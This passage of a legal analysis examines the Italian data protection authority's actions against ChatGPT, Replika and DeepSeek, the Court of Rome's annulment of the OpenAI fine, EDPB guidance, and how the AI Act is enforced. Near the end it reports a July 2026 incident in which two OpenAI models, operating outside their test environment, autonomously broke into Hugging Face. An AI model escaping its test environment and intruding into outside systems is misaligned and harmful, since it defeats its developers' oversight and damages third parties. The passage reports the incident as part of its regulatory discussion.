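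The Tribunale di Roma rejected that inference. It reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB had merely noted that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long breach than a short one. The court added that other national authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland. It also dismissed the argument about the rules in force at the time, because the facts had changed rather than the law.

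The argument from the word "mainly" is not strong, because the word shows that the opinion may cover finished breaches, but not that the EDPB had thought through what should happen to them. The Garante's position is also supported by a later EDPB text, the May 2024 report of its ChatGPT taskforce. As the Cross-Border Data Forum article points out, a footnote in that report recommended transferring pending cases for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature".

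The court's argument from legal certainty was stronger. It is not always clear whether a breach has ended, while the date of a final decision is much easier to establish. If competence depended on whether the breach had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could decide the case. Several authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case, as happened when the Garante kept some breaches and sent others to Ireland.

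The court named several exceptions that allow a national authority to act despite the one-stop-shop, including Article 66, purely local cases and cases that the lead authority declines. It found that none of them applied. Article 66 could hardly have justified the fine anyway, since a fine is not a provisional measure.

### What the court annulled

The court annulled only decision 755. It did not rule on the 2023 block, which came well before the Irish recognition, or on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The judge said the Garante had legitimately opened its proceedings in January 2024.

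The €5.68 million for the publicity campaign was a penalty for disobeying the Garante's conditions for ending the block, and it was overturned with the rest of the fine. The ruling therefore does affect urgent orders in one way. An authority may have full power to impose conditions on a company and then lose the power to punish it for ignoring them, if the company gains an establishment elsewhere before the authority decides.

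### A gap in enforcement?

Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, published a critique of the full judgment in June 2026. In *Establish, Then Escape?* they object that the court took the case away from the Garante without showing that the Irish authority could take it over. An authority takes the lead on a company because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. Christakis and Monga fear that no authority can now punish OpenAI for its conduct at the launch.

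They use DeepSeek to show how far the problem could extend. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel, with no lead authority. If DeepSeek opened an EU establishment and obtained recognition a month before one of them issued a fine, the Court of Rome's reasoning would invalidate that fine and every other pending one. The new lead authority might also be unable to punish conduct that had ended in other countries before the company arrived.

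The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less concerned in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), writing that the file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish authority will presumably deal with the merits. Opinion 8/2019 gives this reading some support, since a new lead authority that continues a pending case would seem to have jurisdiction over the conduct at issue. But the opinion is not binding, and the court did not say that Ireland could punish what OpenAI did before it had an establishment there.

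The data leak is the hardest example for the optimists. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes that the deadline for reporting it passed before OpenAI formed its Irish company. The gap is therefore a serious possibility, but not proven. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

Order 33 might survive even if DeepSeek opened an EU establishment. The Garante has already declared the company's processing unlawful and definitively banned it, which looks like the kind of final decision that Opinion 8/2019 protects. But the Garante left its investigation open, so a court could treat the order as an interim step.

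### The appeals and the Irish authority

The Garante could challenge the judgment before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. In March 2026 the Garante had not yet seen the reasons for the judgment and was not ready to decide whether to appeal. PPC Land still described an appeal as possible in June. As of November 2026, the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ended with the annulment and listed no appeal. There is no public record of an appeal, though this does not prove that the Garante dropped the case.

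There is no public record of an Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch, though the Irish authority has acted against other AI developers. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. That August it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Those cases concerned current or planned processing by companies already under the authority's supervision, so they do not show whether the authority could punish OpenAI for what happened before February 2024.

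Luka's pending challenge could test the Court of Rome's reasoning sooner. If a court accepted Luka's 2023 claim that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, the company could argue that its case belonged to the Dutch authority. However, the Court of Rome treated the Irish authority's formal recognition of OpenAI's subsidiary as decisive, and there is no public record of any regulator recognising a Luka establishment.

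## Whether data protection law suits general-purpose AI

The Court of Rome decided which authority could fine OpenAI without ruling on the merits, so it did not settle whether the GDPR is a sensible way to regulate general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. That debate began the day after the ChatGPT order. The law has changed considerably since then, and some of the objections to using the GDPR remain more convincing than others.

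### The law that was already there

In spring 2023 the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The GDPR already covered any company serving people in Italy, and it let the Garante act before finishing an investigation.

Guido Scorza, one of the Garante's four members, gave the press three reasons for the ChatGPT order, according to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023). The first was that OpenAI had trained its algorithm on data about billions of people without telling them.

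A central argument for the GDPR is that it protects the billions of people whose data may be used to train AI models, including those who never use them. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT but whose name appears on a web page is not OpenAI's customer, so consumer law offers little help. Under the GDPR, that person can demand information, object to the training and complain to a data protection authority.

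Dessislava Savova, a technology lawyer at Clifford Chance, told Reuters that the order showed the GDPR gave regulators tools to help shape the future of AI. The firm described the Garante's method as "stop the processing first – investigate later" and said it was arguably a good way to open a dialogue. OpenAI's managers did meet the panel within a week. But the method depends on a company wanting the Italian market, and DeepSeek said it did not want it.

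In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, the Belgian lawyer Etienne Wéry (2023) accused the Garante of bringing out a bazooka, with more success as publicity than as law. He thought the decision was hasty and thinly reasoned, and that it missed the fundamental issues AI raises under the GDPR. His complaint is about how the Garante used the GDPR, so one can accept it and still think the GDPR was the right law to use. The deeper analysis he wanted came later, mostly from the EDPB.

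### Generated text and the duty of accuracy

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected. Both rules suit a database better than a language model, which may get a person's job right in one answer and wrong in the next. OpenAI said in April 2023 that correcting such errors was technically impossible for the time being, according to Clifford Chance. If no developer can meet a duty, regulators have grounds to stop any chatbot they choose, which is a good reason to doubt that the duty suits language models.

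The counterargument is that a false criminal record harms the person described as much when it comes from a language model as when it comes from a database. The article *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale* treats a model's probabilistic errors as an interference with personal identity, to be balanced against freedom of expression and of enterprise.

The taskforce that the EDPB had set up after the Garante's order published its report in May 2024. The report was the EDPB's first official document on how the GDPR applies to AI, and its views were preliminary, as the law firm William Fry notes in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The taskforce wanted developers to warn users that the text may be biased or made up, but found such warnings "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).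 It also rejected OpenAI's main defence, holding that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

That is stricter than the Garante's position in 2023, when it let OpenAI erase data where correction was impossible. It is also difficult to apply. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* points out that OpenAI was still steering people from correction towards erasure. Erasure can stop a false statement without replacing it with a true one. The taskforce did not explain how a developer could do better, and the Garante has since passed the question to Ireland, so this remains the objection to using the GDPR with the weakest answer.

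### A legal basis for scraped training data

Training a large model usually means copying much of the public web. Developers cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned there for consent, and they have no contract with non-users, so in practice they are left with legitimate interest as a legal basis. The Garante provisionally allowed OpenAI to rely on it in 2023. Scorza, speaking in a personal capacity while the OpenAI investigation was still open, took a stricter view, saying that publicly available data was not for training algorithms and that people should at least have "an easy and effective way to opt-out", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Scorza*. He conceded that this would be difficult in practice.

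The Irish authority asked the EDPB for guidance in September 2024, because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed in December. It allows developers to rely on legitimate interest if they pass a test with three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
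2. The processing must be necessary. A developer fails if it could reach the same end in a less intrusive way, for instance with less personal data.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. This depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data are online at all.

A developer can strengthen its case on the third step by excluding websites that object to scraping, or by letting people opt out before it collects any data. The EDPB left each case to the national authorities, so developers know what they have to prove but can't be sure that an authority will accept their case.

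The EDPB's opinion also accepts that the GDPR does not apply to a finished model that passes a demanding test of anonymity. Some developers had argued that the regulation applies to no finished model, because such models contain only statistics. Under the test, the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer has to document why its model qualifies. A chatbot that answers questions about named people from its training data would have difficulty passing.

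EU legislators may soon settle the matter in developers' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The member states agreed on their version of the package's data protection provisions on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new Article 88bis of the GDPR would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and running AI. Many developers already do this, but the practice is disputed, and the new article would write it into law, as the German site KIberblick explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

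The member states rejected a potentially larger change, a narrower definition of personal data that could have taken some data out of the GDPR entirely. The Commission had proposed it, but the Council kept the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The privacy group noyb still calls the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Its founder, Max Schrems, argues that the profits of AI companies would typically outweigh the right to privacy, even for people who have never been their customers. The group also says that the safeguards in the text, including the right to object, merely repeat the GDPR. Its claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful may be overstated, because the new article refers back to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. But if legislators declare the interest legitimate in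 advance, an authority will find it harder to decide that people's rights outweigh it.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. In early October, Parliament's political camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). If the Council's text became law, the Garante could hardly repeat its 2023 finding that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training. Its findings on information, accuracy and age checks would be largely unaffected because they rested on other articles.

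### One country, one unchanged model

The ChatGPT order imposed a limitation on processing, one of the milder remedies, which stopped the service in Italy but left the model unchanged. According to Opinion 28/2024, an authority that finds unlawful training can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. The Garante did not order erasure in any of its three urgent orders, and it would have had great difficulty enforcing such an order against DeepSeek.

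DeepSeek also publishes its models for others to download, so even a successful erasure order would leave copies elsewhere. The opinion gives authorities another option, because a company that runs someone else's model must make its own appropriate check that the developer did not break the law, and cannot ignore an authority's finding that it did. The Garante could act much more easily against an Italian firm running a DeepSeek model on its own servers than against the company in Hangzhou. However, order 33 dealt with the chatbot and did not rule on how DeepSeek had trained the model.

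### Sorting the grounds of the three orders

The Garante may also have used data protection charges to pursue other concerns, such as children's safety or Chinese access to data. The grounds for the orders fall into four groups.

| Group | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Missing privacy information; no valid legal basis | No information for users or non-users; no legal basis for training | Incomplete policy in English only; no stated legal basis; no EU representative; failure to cooperate |
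| Child protection | No age check; unsuitable replies | No age check; unsuitable replies | None |
| Accuracy of output | None | False statements about people | None |
| Foreign storage | None | None | Data stored in China |

Data handling is the only issue that appears in all three orders. Accuracy and the storage of data abroad appear once each, and in both cases the Garante had other grounds for finding a breach.

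It is less clear that data handling alone justified a ban. A company can rewrite a poor privacy notice in days, so a poor notice is a weak reason to stop a service. In 2023 much of the urgency came from concern about children. The Garante listed the missing age check first when it explained why the ChatGPT limitation had to cover everyone in Italy. Clifford Chance describes that ground as pivotal, but Scorza left it out of his three reasons.

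The GDPR provides some protection specifically for children, including a rule on their consent in Article 8. But the regulation governs what a company does with a child's data, while the Garante was also worried about what the chatbot might tell the child. An age gate addresses both problems, which probably explains why the Garante could combine them so easily. It does not protect emotionally fragile adults, who were also part of the concern about Replika.

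On DeepSeek, Roberta Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* (2025) emphasises who controls Europeans' data once it leaves Europe. Chinese law gives the state broad access to data that companies hold, and the GDPR has rules for this situation. Article 45 permits transfers to countries whose protection the Commission has recognised as adequate, and China is not one of them. Article 46 permits other transfers if the company provides safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses. Romano notes that the Garante relied on the security rules and did not rule on these provisions.

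Romano's reading fits the international reaction, since Taiwan, Australia and NASA also restricted DeepSeek. It explains less of the order itself, because most of the grounds would apply equally to an American company with the same privacy policy and the same refusal to answer. The Garante also did not use the articles most relevant to sovereignty.

### Risks outside all four groups

When the Garante stopped ChatGPT, it restricted the use of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI remained free to build a more powerful model with other people's data. Elon Musk and others had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Il Foglio's (2023) remark that the Garante's president had in effect granted Musk's wish for a moratorium on generative AI is therefore misleading.

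None of the four groups covers what a model can do. Someone could use a chatbot to design a weapon or write malicious software without involving any personal data, so a developer could solve every privacy problem and still have a dangerous model. The EDPB accepts that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of a model when no personal data are processed, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

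The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed a July 2026 incident in which two of its models, operating outside their test environment, autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the models had reached personal data, the GDPR's rules on security and data breaches could have applied, but they would not have helped an authority decide whether OpenAI had tested the models safely or whether it should have built them.

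The GDPR covers some misuse of AI. The nude-image app Clothoff processed pictures of identifiable people, so the Garante could stop it with an ordinary limitation order. The regulation also suits AI that companies and airports use on particular people. In 2025 the Garante suspended a facial recognition system at Milan's Linate airport that had centrally stored the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. Fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks are harder to stop under the GDPR, because the user who causes the harm may be anonymous and the developer may have handled everyone's data correctly.

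### The AI Act and its enforcers

The AI Act fills part of this gap. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), makers of the most advanced models must also address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Garante's orders did not cover these risks.

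The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties for the whole EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require a provider to withdraw a model and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Because there is only one enforcer, a developer cannot change its regulator by opening an office in Dublin, as OpenAI in effect did under the GDPR.

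The AI Office may have too few staff to use these powers well. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Garante had a similar weakness in 2023, when it employed 144 people and was looking for three AI advisers, as ThePrint reported.

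National authorities share responsibility for other parts of the Act, including the rule that chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI. By March 2026 only eight countries had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to Yicai, although the deadline was August 2025.

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, assigned AI oversight to two government agencies. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises AI systems on the market and can impose penalties, while the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) oversees the bodies that certify them. The Garante had put itself forward for the role in 2024 but was not chosen, though the law leaves its data protection powers intact. The law also requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI, which gives Italy a rule on children and chatbots that does not depend on the GDPR alone.

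Amendments to the AI Act in force since July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, a change the European Parliament approved (*AI Act*, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December, so an app like Clothoff now falls under the AI Act as well as the GDPR.

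Romano expected that the Garante would have demanded further safeguards from DeepSeek, especially on transparency, if the AI Act had been fully applicable in January 2025. Europe and Italy have since divided the work so that those demands would have to come from the AI Office or ACN. The Garante could still order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but only for breaches of data protection law.
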